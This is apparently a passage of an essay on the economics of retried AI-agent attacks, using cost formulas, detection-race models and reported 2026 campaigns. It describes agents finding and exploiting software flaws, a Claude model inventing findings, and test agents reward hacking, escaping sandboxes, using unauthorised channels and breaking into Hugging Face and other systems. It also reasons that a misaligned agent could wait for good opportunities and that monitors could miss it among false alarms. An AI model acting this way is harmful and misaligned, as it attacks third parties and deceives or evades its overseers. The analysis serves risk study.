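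The reply better measures the cost of a typical task because it uses the cost of the task itself. However, the 3 percent figure excludes failed runs, which C/p has to include. At a 50 percent success rate, each success takes two runs on average, and some of the reasoning models' failed runs were expensive. Ord's figures are more relevant to someone who needs one particular hard task done and will keep paying until it is. The reply's method is much closer to the situation of an attacker with many targets, who can set a low budget, abandon any run that exceeds it and try the next target.

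If computing costs only 3 percent as much as human labour, checking makes up an even larger share of the total cost. For the 40-hour task and the 40-hour horizon, computing would cost $360 per success and checking would still cost $2,400.

### Why an average success rate misleads

All of these costs assume that p is the same for every task of a given length. An attacker who retries can be badly wrong about this even when the average is right. Suppose that an agent succeeds against 1 percent of the targets it tries. Perhaps every target yields 1 percent of the time. Or perhaps 1 percent of targets always yield and the rest never do. There are also many possibilities in between:

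| What lies behind the 1% average | At least one success from 100 tries at one random target | At least one success from one try at each of 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Every target yields 1% of the time | 63% | 63% |
| A tenth of targets yield 10% of the time, the rest never | 10% | 63% |
| 1% of targets always yield, the rest never | 1% | 63% |

Spreading attempts across targets works equally well in all three cases, because an attempt on a new target always has a 1 percent chance of success. Retrying the same target works that well only if all targets are alike. Otherwise, each failure makes it more likely that the target is one of the hopeless ones. In the middle row, ten failures in a row reduce the next attempt's chance of success from 1 percent to less than 0.4 percent.

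An attacker with an unlimited supply of equally promising targets should therefore try each one only once, much as a spammer does. A few retries make sense if researching a new target costs far more than running the agent again, or if the agent can learn from its failures. An attacker who wants one particular company's files must keep trying that company, and the average success rate across all companies may be a very poor guide to the cost of breaking into it.

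METR's tests show that agents' results fall somewhere between the extremes. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved roughly a third on every run, a third on some runs and a third on none. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had a 50 percent chance of solving each task on every run, it would have solved 98 percent of them at least once in six runs, but about a third remained unsolved.

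The pattern is general. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Zhao cites Fithian's finding that 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. Task length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time, so raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

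This affects the choice between Ord's curve and Hamilton's. Zhao proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the kind of curve that people have read as a declining rate. If half of all tasks have a half-life of two hours and the other half have one of 20 hours, the agent solves 56 percent of four-hour tasks on average. By Ord's rule it should solve 31 percent of eight-hour tasks, the square of 56 percent, but it solves 41 percent. The agent seems to become more reliable as it works because almost all the long tasks it solves are easy ones.

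The number of attempts an attacker needs depends on which of the two explanations is right. If every eight-hour task had a 41 percent chance of success, each would take 2.4 attempts on average. If the tasks are instead a mix of easy and hard ones, the easy ones take 1.3 attempts on average and the hard ones take 16, so an attacker who wants to finish all of them needs an average of 8.7 attempts per task. When tasks differ in difficulty, an average success rate always understates the attempts needed, so the "about 6 attempts" for a task four times the horizon is a minimum.

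Repeated runs can help distinguish between the explanations. Under a constant failure rate, succeeding four times in a row at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a four-hour task, so the horizon for four successes out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites a study of METR's data in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, because repeated runs at the same task have the same outcome more often than this rule assumes. For five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao's tests are evidence against a failure rate that stays constant or declines within a task, although this depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao concludes that the failure rate may rise during a task, or that human time may be a loose measure of difficulty. Deciding between these possibilities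 would require testing the same task at several lengths.

Research on repeated sampling, in which a language model answers the same question many times, has found the same unevenness on a larger scale. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had a model try to fix real software bugs. It fixed 15.9 percent of them with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250, compared with 43 percent for the best single-attempt system of the time. But if every bug had had the same 15.9 percent chance of being fixed on every attempt, 20 attempts would have fixed 97 percent of them.

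Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why such curves flatten without levelling off completely. On any single problem, the chance of continued failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula for independent attempts predicts. Across a whole set of problems, progress is much slower, because a few problems have extremely low success rates and eventually account for most of the remaining failures. An attacker who keeps retrying a list of targets should expect a similar pattern, with many early successes and then more and more attempts needed for each additional one.

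### When a failure looks like a success

An attacker has to recognise the failures to throw them away. Some successes are obvious, such as a payment that arrives or a password that works, but others are not. An agent may report that it has copied a company's most valuable files when it has copied something worthless, or that it has found a security flaw that doesn't exist.

Suppose that p is 1 percent and that an automatic checker passes every real success but also wrongly passes 5 percent of failures. In 10,000 runs there are 100 real successes and 9,900 failures, and the checker passes 495 of the failures. Only 100 of the 595 accepted results, or about 17 percent, are real. In general, if the checker wrongly passes a share e of failures, the real share of accepted results is

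p/(p + (1 − p)e).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. A million runs would produce 100 times as many real successes and 100 times as many false ones.

What does matter is how the checker's error rate compares with the agent's success rate. The same checker would be perfectly adequate for a good agent:

| Agent's success rate | Accepted results that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
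| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

If an agent succeeds 1 percent of the time, the checker can wrongly pass only about one failure in 900 for 90 percent of the accepted results to be real. The less reliable the agent is, the smaller the share of failures the checker can pass. Wrongly rejecting some real successes does less harm. Rejecting half of them would double the number of runs needed per success, which is tolerable if runs are cheap.

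A false success is an attacker's false positive in Herley's sense, since following it up costs money and yields nothing. Even a poor automatic checker can save a lot of money. Suppose a run costs $2 and a person needs half an hour, worth $15, to find out whether it really worked. If the person checks every run, each success costs $1,700. If the automatic checker costs almost nothing and the person examines only the results it passes, there are about six to examine per real success, and each success costs $289, most of which is again computing. An attacker who can afford to examine a few false successes therefore has little reason to want a perfect checker. A much better one is needed when a single false success would be very damaging, perhaps because acting on it would alert the victim.

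When targets differ, retrying until something passes lowers the share of accepted results that are real. In the earlier case, 1 percent of targets always yield and the rest never do. After one run against each target, 17 percent of the accepted results are real. If the attacker keeps rerunning the rejected targets, up to ten runs each, the later rounds add no real successes, but the checker still wrongly accepts some failures in each round. By the end it has wrongly accepted 40 percent of the targets, and fewer than 3 percent of the accepted results are real.

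*Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined whether a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by writing program after program until one passed the tests. No amount of retrying could bring a weak enough model up to a strong model's single-attempt accuracy, because tests don't cover everything and some wrong programs pass. More thorough testing of the programs that had passed showed that weaker models produced more of these false successes. When a false success did more harm than giving no answer, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

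Because the checker sets the limit, later researchers have tried to improve it. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combined many imperfect checkers, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. Using the combined checker to choose among repeated answers brought an ordinary model up to about the accuracy of o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained specially for reasoning. If two checkers each wrongly pass 5 percent of failures and make their mistakes independently, only 0.25 percent of failures pass both, and the share of accepted results that are real successes rises from 17 to 80 percent. The second checker doesn't help if it wrongly passes the same failures as the first.

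Agents can also learn to satisfy a checker without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR chose tasks that a computer can score automatically, but still searches the runs for signs of reward hacking and has several people review anything flagged. The roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, but the whole evaluation, including repairs and restarts, usually takes at least one or two weeks.

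Work that no program can score is harder still. METR had models design tests of AI for its own use, and Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none of them good enough to use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar trial at the research group Epoch AI, where none of six models met the standard expected of an employee. On tasks like these, an attacker would face both a low success rate and a high cost of checking the results. Frauds that end in a payment avoid the second problem, because the attacker knows an attempt has worked when the victim's money arrives.

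## What have AI agents achieved by trying many times?

A successful theft of cryptocurrency is just as easy to recognise. Many financial services on blockchains are *smart contracts*, programs that hold cryptocurrency and automatically pay it out by fixed rules. A mistake in the program can let a stranger take the money. Anyone can read the code and see how much the contract holds.

In October 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic's fellowship programme, ran agents against 2,849 recent smart contracts with no known flaws. They used a simulated copy of the blockchain, so nobody lost money. OpenAI's GPT-5 made one attempt at each contract and found two it could steal from. The search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per attempt and $1,738 per success. Each success would have brought in $1,847 on average, for an average profit of $109.

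An attack that worked about once in 1,400 attempts was profitable, but the total profit was only $218. One theft was worth about $2,500 and the other about $1,200, so if GPT-5 had found only the larger one, the search would have lost nearly $1,000. If searches like this find two flaws on average, about 41 percent of them will find one or none by chance. The costs also exclude the researchers' time, and a single day's wages could have used up the profit.

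The attack would have been impractical without a way to choose targets. About 9.4 million contracts had appeared on that blockchain in six months, and trying them all would have cost around $11.5 million. Simple filters, such as requiring recent trading and at least $1,000 available to trade, cut the list to 2,849. Herley argued that per-target attacks need value that is concentrated and visible, and the value in smart contracts is both.

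Most of the failures probably involved contracts that had no flaw to find. Ten models with eight attempts each together exploited 207 (51 percent) of 405 contracts that real attackers had already robbed. If GPT-5 also finds about half of all flaws, the two it found imply that only about four of the 2,849 contracts had one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the same contracts and found only the same two flaws.

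Other people were also looking for such flaws. Four days after the agents found the smaller flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous, well-meaning hacker rescued the money exposed by the larger one. These events confirm that the flaws were real, but they also mean that an attacker's gain depends on reaching the money before anyone else does.

The costs are falling quickly. The median number of tokens needed for a successful theft fell by 70 percent over four generations of Claude models, so an attacker gets about 3.4 times as many successes for the same money. Better models can also take more from each victim. In simulation, GPT-5 took $1.12 million from one contract and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from the same contract, although both count as one success in a success rate.

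### The winning run and the whole search

Anthropic's researchers have used the same approach to look for unknown flaws in ordinary software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes searches by a model that Anthropic initially gave only to selected partners. The researchers ran the model many times on each piece of software, usually starting each run on a different file so that it wouldn't keep finding the same flaw.

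About 1,000 AI agent runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, found a 27-year-old flaw that would let a stranger crash other people's machines. The whole search cost just under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

But $20,000 overstates the cost per success for an attacker who can use any weakness, because the search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, each cost about $500. An attacker who needs one particular kind of weakness may still have to pay for the whole search.

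A search of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. It found several important flaws, including one that had been there for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues thought the 16-year-old flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack.

AI agents' success rates at exploiting software flaws, a separate task from finding them, have risen abruptly. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 flaws it had already found in Firefox and asked it to write programs that exploited them. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total, or $2,000 per success. Both programs worked only in a test environment that lacked some of a real browser's protections. Mythos Preview produced working programs 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated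 the experiment, again without the browser's full protections.

In another test, the researchers ran each model once on about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Opus 4.6 never gained full control of a program, but Mythos Preview did so on ten separate targets. That success rate, about one in 700, is low but high enough to be useful to an attacker. For hard tasks, waiting for a better model may be much cheaper than paying for more retries.

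Mythos Preview also had failures that retrying didn't fix. In several thousand scans of Linux, it found flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but it couldn't turn any of them into a working attack because of Linux's layers of defence. When it started with an ordinary user's access to the computer, it combined flaws to gain full control in nearly a dozen cases.

Agents can also complete long attacks some of the time. MindStudio, a software company, describes a simulated attack on a corporate network that the UK's AI Security Institute uses as a test. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos finished three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 finished two. If all the steps were equally hard, an agent with a 30 percent success rate would get each one right about 96 percent of the time. An agent this reliable needs only a few attempts, even though Herring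 was right that an intruder must succeed at every step. But with only ten runs, the true success rate for Mythos could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

### A hundred breaches for about $5,000

Real attackers seldom publish their failures, but in autumn 2026 some revealed them by accident. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge searched the web for unprotected control panels of Cairn, an open-source system for coordinating AI agents. In *Inside Cairn* (2026), he describes more than 20 panels that criminals were probably using. One Chinese-speaking group ran 14 of them, with over 1,100 attack projects, mostly against organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia.

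One hacker's AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites from 25 September to mid-October and succeeded at over 100, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report. Fagerland estimated that the computing cost about $5,000, or $50 per breach. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports the same estimate as $5 per project and a success rate of about 10 percent.

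Fagerland couldn't see how much computing the agents had used, so the cost is very uncertain. But even at ten times the estimate, each breach would cost $500, while the Storm botnet's pharmacy spam would have cost about $990 per sale at the going price for delivery. Each agent attempt cost far more than a spam message, but a much larger share of the attempts succeeded, so each success cost less.

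Like the smart contract researchers, the attackers used cheap automatic checks to choose their targets. A typical task listed sites that software had confirmed were real shops with many visitors. This probably raised the value of each success more than the success rate, because a busy shop isn't necessarily easier to break into.

A breach doesn't make money by itself, however. The group apparently wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems to make money from later. Reuters identified the victims independently but couldn't establish how much data the attackers took. Deere, which makes farm equipment, found no sign that the attackers had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, an appliance maker, said the affected site held only product support information. If one breach in 20 eventually made money, each of those would cost $1,000 in computing, plus the work of collecting the money.

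These are the campaigns with enough published figures to compare:

| Campaign | Attempts | Successes | Total spending | Cost per success | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart contracts, GPT-5 | 2,849 | 2 simulated thefts | $3,476 | $1,738 | Blockchain simulator |
| OpenBSD, Mythos Preview | About 1,000 | 1 flaw of the most serious kind found | Under $20,000 | Under $20,000 | Researchers, before the flaw was fixed |
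| Firefox, Opus 4.6 | Several hundred | 2 working attack programs | About $4,000 | About $2,000 | Researchers' test environment |
| Websites, Cairn agents | Over 1,200 | Over 100 breaches | About $5,000 | About $50 | NorForge and Reuters, in part |

The Cairn figures are the weakest of the four. The researchers confirmed some breaches directly, but Radar Digital notes that groups differed in what they counted as a completed operation. Attackers who leave their panels open are also unlikely to be typical. Still, even a much smaller number of real breaches would show that Herring's tally of 115 AI-driven attacks without a breach is a poor guide to what agents can achieve.

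For most other campaigns, only the successes are known. Claims Journal mentions two that the security company Gambit investigated. Gambit reported in August 2026 that extortionists had used an AI tool to break into seven organisations, and in September that agents had helped to breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 recovered agent sessions and at least 14 breached companies. That is about 70 sessions per breached company, but it isn't a success rate because many sessions may have concerned the same target.

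Some attackers may avoid paying for their failed attempts. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports an automated attack in October on OpenCode, an AI coding platform. The attackers broke into the accounts of 1.4 percent of users and spent those users' money, up to $1,700 in some cases. An attacker who ran agents on stolen accounts would pay almost nothing per attempt, much as Storm's owners used other people's computers and electricity.

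An agent can also complete an attack in a way that defeats its purpose. CX Today's *First Fully Autonomous AI Ransomware Campaign Raises the Stakes for Enterprise Cybersecurity* describes an agent that encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records, deleted the originals and demanded Bitcoin. It never saved the encryption key, so the records were permanently lost and the attacker had nothing to offer in return for payment. A victim who didn't know this might still have paid.

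### How much work people still do

The number of attacks a human group can make depends largely on how many people it has. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build this limit into nine models of cybercrime. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Using these models, the researchers estimate that AI raises all four factors, and that no single factor accounts for most of the increase in risk. The nine security experts they consulted disagreed much more about quantities, such as attempts per year, than about chances of success. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

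If ten people working full time can make 150 attacks a year, each attack takes about 133 hours of work, which costs nearly $970 at the American minimum wage. At that rate, the group would need eight years to attack 1,200 targets. The Cairn agents did it in about three weeks, at roughly $5 per target. Successful intrusions typically took them around 23 hours. If the failures took as long, about 55 agents must have been running at once, day and night.

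This comparison makes the agents look better than they are, because a human group's attack may also include choosing the victim, negotiating and collecting the money. The agents mostly did the steps between choosing the victim and negotiating. Automating those steps removes the limit on attempts, but a criminal can still turn only so many successes into money.

Earlier campaigns needed much more human direction. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* gives Gambit's figures for an operator who used AI to break into nine government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Investigators recovered 1,088 of the operator's prompts, or about 120 for each body, and 5,317 commands the AI had run. If each prompt took five minutes to write and follow up, the operator spent about 10 hours on each body. The operator's instructions in the Cairn campaign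 were less than 100 Chinese characters long.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude for espionage. According to The Blaze, Anthropic had high confidence that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. FoxxeLabs' *First AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack Campaign Marks New Era of Autonomous Threats* reports that they had roughly 30 targets and that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic's report described only a handful of successful intrusions, which suggests a success rate of perhaps 10 to 15 percent.

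According to the same report, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. This limited the automation, because the hackers had to check its results before relying on them.

In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker succeeded mostly where passwords were weak and repeatedly failed against up-to-date systems. When a target was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one.

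This is what the economics of mass attacks predicts for an attacker with thousands of possible victims. A spy who wants one particular organisation's secrets can less easily switch to another target.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In 2026, agents also attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack. Claims Journal reports that agents from major AI companies escaped from test environments, broke into government websites and tried to manipulate people without permission. Nolan (2026) reported in September that there had been more incidents at OpenAI than first thought (*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

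Anthropic had similar incidents while testing agents' hacking abilities. ControlPlane, a security company, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, stopped its cyber testing programme and informed the victims. METR then carried out an independent review. According to Sophos, another security company, the agents had used common weaknesses such as poor passwords. In one incident, an agent reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

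These incidents show how harmful attempts can accumulate without an attacker who pays for them. If only one run in 10,000 had gone wrong, 141,006 runs would have contained about 14 such cases, and finding them would have meant searching the whole record. The incidents don't show that the agents had harmful aims of their own. Anthropic's agents had been told to attack something, and Sophos points out that a model may be unable to tell a fictional target from a real one.

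The rate may also change between models, so a developer can't assume that a new model will have the same rate as an old one. ControlPlane notes that Anthropic's most recent research model stopped by itself when it detected that a computer belonged to a different cloud account.

### False findings as a cost to others

An agent that searches for security flaws produces false findings as well as real ones, and the person running it can leave others to check them. Volunteers and small teams maintain much open-source software. Many projects accept reports of security flaws from anybody, and some have paid rewards for reports of real flaws.

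The best-known example is curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports appeared to be worthless AI output, and only about 5 percent of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. Three or four people reviewed each report, often for half an hour and sometimes for several hours. At three people and half an hour per report, the team spent about 30 person-hours for every real vulnerability.

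The senders had little reason to be careful. By then curl had paid more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, an average of about $1,100 each. If a chatbot's report costs $1 in computing and effort, the sender makes a profit when one report in 1,000 wins an average reward. As with spam, the recipients lose time to the failures. The curl team would need about 1,500 hours to read the other 999 reports. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

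Anthropic's work with Mozilla, which develops Firefox, shows that checking reports is a burden even when they are good. When Opus 4.6 found its first flaw in the browser, three Anthropic researchers confirmed it before reporting it. While they did, the model found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send all the findings in bulk without checking each one, and so took on much of the checking itself.

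Ben Asher and colleagues scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports, which led to 22 recognised vulnerabilities, 14 of them serious. An automatic tool had confirmed that the crashes were real, and Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs were genuine. But not every genuine bug is a security problem, so Mozilla's staff still had to decide which ones were.

Anthropic paid professional reviewers to check Mythos Preview's reports before sending them out. The reviewers gave flaws exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of 198 cases, so the main difficulty was now the number of real flaws rather than false alarms. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Responsible researchers have to wait for those repairs, while an attacker who finds the same flaws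 can use them immediately.

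## When does getting noticed cost more than the attempt itself?

Defenders soon blacklisted most of the computers that sent Storm's spam, but the botnet's owners could infect new ones. If blacklisting had made all 75,869 computers useless, buying replacements at 10 to 18 cents each would have cost between $7,600 and $13,700, several times the $2,732 that the pharmacy campaign took in. So a failed message cost almost nothing mainly because the owners could replace blacklisted computers for free.

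Storm's owners also had little reason to fear the police. Herley assumed that people who attack over the internet run a negligible risk of arrest, and that the cost of their attempts limits them instead. He contrasted this with earlier models that leave out the attacker's costs and treat the chance of being caught as the main limit.

### Putting a price on notice

One of those earlier models is in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, in which Schechter and Smith (2003) studied a thief who has found a flaw in widely used software and robs one organisation after another. A theft succeeds with probability s and brings in loot worth L. With probability c, it leads to a conviction and a fine F, or a prison sentence that the thief dislikes equally. The fine can follow a failed theft as well as a successful one. Each theft also carries a chance, h, that defenders discover the flaw and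 repair it everywhere. The thief can therefore expect 1/h thefts, and the flaw is worth

(s × L − c × F)/h.

If each theft brings in $10,000 on average after the expected fine, and has a 5 percent chance of exposing the flaw it exploits and so ending the thefts, the thief can expect to make $200,000 from 20 thefts. Doubling the chance of exposure halves both figures, even if the police never catch anybody.

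A noticed failure can therefore cost an attacker a penalty, the means of making further attempts, or both. The *exposure cost* of a failure is the chance that somebody notices it, q, times the loss that follows, K. With this included, an attempt pays when

pG > (1 − p)(C + qK).

Suppose an attempt costs $1 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing in $1 million. Each attempt gains about $1,000 on average, so the attacker should make as many as possible. Now suppose somebody notices 10 percent of the failures, and each one noticed costs the attacker $50,000 in seized money and lost equipment. The average failure now costs $5,001, and each attempt loses about $4,000 on average.

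To make a profit, this attacker would have to get the chance of being noticed below 2 percent or the loss below $10,000. Cheaper computing would hardly help, because even free computing would save only $1 per attempt.

Some attackers who use AI agents seem to lose very little when they are noticed. The hacker whose Cairn agents attacked more than 1,200 websites in autumn 2026 failed about 1,100 times. If each failure had had even a 1 percent chance of ending the campaign, the campaign would have had about a one in 60,000 chance of surviving them all. Some of the websites' owners may well have noticed the attacks, but they apparently couldn't do much to the attacker.

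When exposure is expensive, it can limit even an automated attack. In Herley's model, a profitable scalable attack always earns more with more targets. Schechter and Smith also considered a thief who robs many organisations at once, before anyone can repair the flaw, and who loses all the loot if caught. Suppose that every target holds the same amount, and that each one adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of losing everything. With n targets, the thief can expect to keep the loot from

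n × (1 − n/1,000)

of them. This is highest at 500 targets, where the thief has an even chance of ending up with nothing. Adding more targets reduces the expected loot. Schechter and Smith thought that automation would itself increase the risk, because a flood of break-ins is easier to spot and an automated attack may run into a defence that its designer didn't expect.

### The race between success and notice

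Sometimes the first notice ends the whole campaign. The attacker then needs to know how likely a success is to come before a notice. Call that chance S. An attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − q), it fails without anyone noticing, which leaves the attacker back at the start with the same chance S. So

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S,

which gives

S = p/(p + (1 − p)q).

For an attacker with a success rate of 0.1 percent, the results are:

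| Share of failures noticed | Average attempts before success or notice | Chance that success comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 1% | 91 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 909 | 91% |

The cost of an attempt doesn't appear in the formula. In the top row, an attacker who could afford a million attempts would get to make only about ten. To have an even chance of succeeding before being noticed, the attacker needs a success rate about as high as the chance that somebody notices a failure. Retrying makes up for a low success rate only if each failure is very unlikely to be noticed.

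The formula assumes that defenders respond immediately, but attempts may continue while they decide what to do. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, 700 more attempts would give the attacker an even chance of another success. Thousands of copies of an agent working at once could make those attempts within minutes.

Defenders may also ignore a warning. If somebody notices 1 percent of failures but the defenders act only on the fourth warning, the attacker's chance of succeeding before they act rises from 9 to 32 percent.

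### When the AI has its own aims

An AI agent pursuing a harmful aim of its own can't go to prison and may have no money to lose, but one noticed failure may lead the developer to retrain, withdraw or restrict every copy of it. That loss is hard to express in dollars, so the race formula is more useful here than the break-even rule.

In the earlier example, an agent tried 50 times in 50 million runs to copy itself to an outside computer, and the chance of at least one success was 18 percent under Ord's rule and 93 percent under Hamilton's. Those figures hold only if failures have no consequences. If the developer notices one failure in ten and immediately prevents further attempts, the chances fall to about 4 and 35 percent.

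An agent that understood these odds would have reason to wait for a good opportunity, much as Herley's attacker pursues only the best prospects when victims are rare. A long record with no noticed attempts would then be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Developers may also mistake harmful attempts for ordinary errors. Agents often fail for innocent reasons, and only one run in a million in this example contains an attempt. If a monitoring system wrongly flagged one ordinary run in 1,000, it would raise 50,000 false alarms and at most 50 real ones. The developer would face the same problem as a fraudster looking for rare victims. Staff who had checked hundreds of alerts without finding anything might start to dismiss them.

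### What happened after agents were caught in 2026

In 2026, AI companies' agents broke into real computer systems during testing. The agents apparently had no harmful aims of their own, but the incidents give some evidence of how often people notice an agent's misbehaviour and how they respond.

The most serious incident involved Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were mostly trying to cheat on a security test. They found unauthorised ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet, then broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Before it took decisive action, OpenAI had several warnings, including an alert on 27 June that Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

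| Date | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Didn't escalate it effectively |
| 27 June | A security alert led to the message board | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity caused an outage | Removed some access, rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing |
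| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the test runs and investigating |

The first sign came about six weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. The people handling the July outage didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in May, so they treated the outage as a security problem with one service and missed the wider problem with the agents' behaviour.

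A victim's discovery may not reach the developer immediately either. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July. For an agent, q should be the chance that someone who can stop it finds out, which may be lower than the chance that a victim notices something wrong.

Unnoticed misbehaviour can also make later misbehaviour more likely, because developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks. OpenAI found that some agents had received rewards after cheating during training, which may have encouraged the models to use similar methods later.

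The agents' persistence made the problem worse. The security test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. When an agent keeps retrying something it can't do, it may turn to methods that its developer never intended.

Anthropic's incidents were even harder to notice. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500, led to break-ins at three organisations. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything. In one run, an agent scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one.

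This suggests that the chance of being noticed immediately can be very low. But the developer had kept a record, so it could still find the break-ins three months later, and one company's discovery led another to look. A criminal's victims have no such record of the whole campaign. The evidence is limited because all six runs broke in. A blocked attempt might be easier to notice, or it might be so ordinary that nobody investigates it.

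### How much the developers' responses cost the agents

The companies acted quickly once they recognised what had happened. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. OpenAI quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the research model mainly responsible. It also delayed training runs, increased monitoring and expanded the training meant to make models behave as intended. In a separate case, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

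Getting noticed had about the worst possible consequences for the quarantined model and much milder ones for others. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI reported no similar quarantine for it.

The pauses in training were also short. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI's pause was only partly a response to the incident. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also judged that another model, Astra, posed a critical cybersecurity risk, and its policy required a pause in such cases.

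Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies had slowed some work but neither was stopping. By 1 September, OpenAI was promising to release GPT-6 Astra "soon", with restrictions on its hacking abilities (Forlini, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026). Outside researchers were testing Astra in October. Still, the delays were not trivial, since OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold in late August.

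ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, then allowed outside cybersecurity testing to resume under new rules. The company also began removing training tasks that reward misbehaviour. But Anthropic says that the most worrying behaviour remains difficult to identify before release, and that this kind of cheating gets harder to reduce as models improve. A developer may therefore notice a failure and retrain the model without removing the cause.

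Governments have also put pressure on the developers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. Lawmakers in Washington were pressing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. That article also mentions a similar break-in by a model that Meta was developing.

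The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The law exempts research, but lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers these tests.

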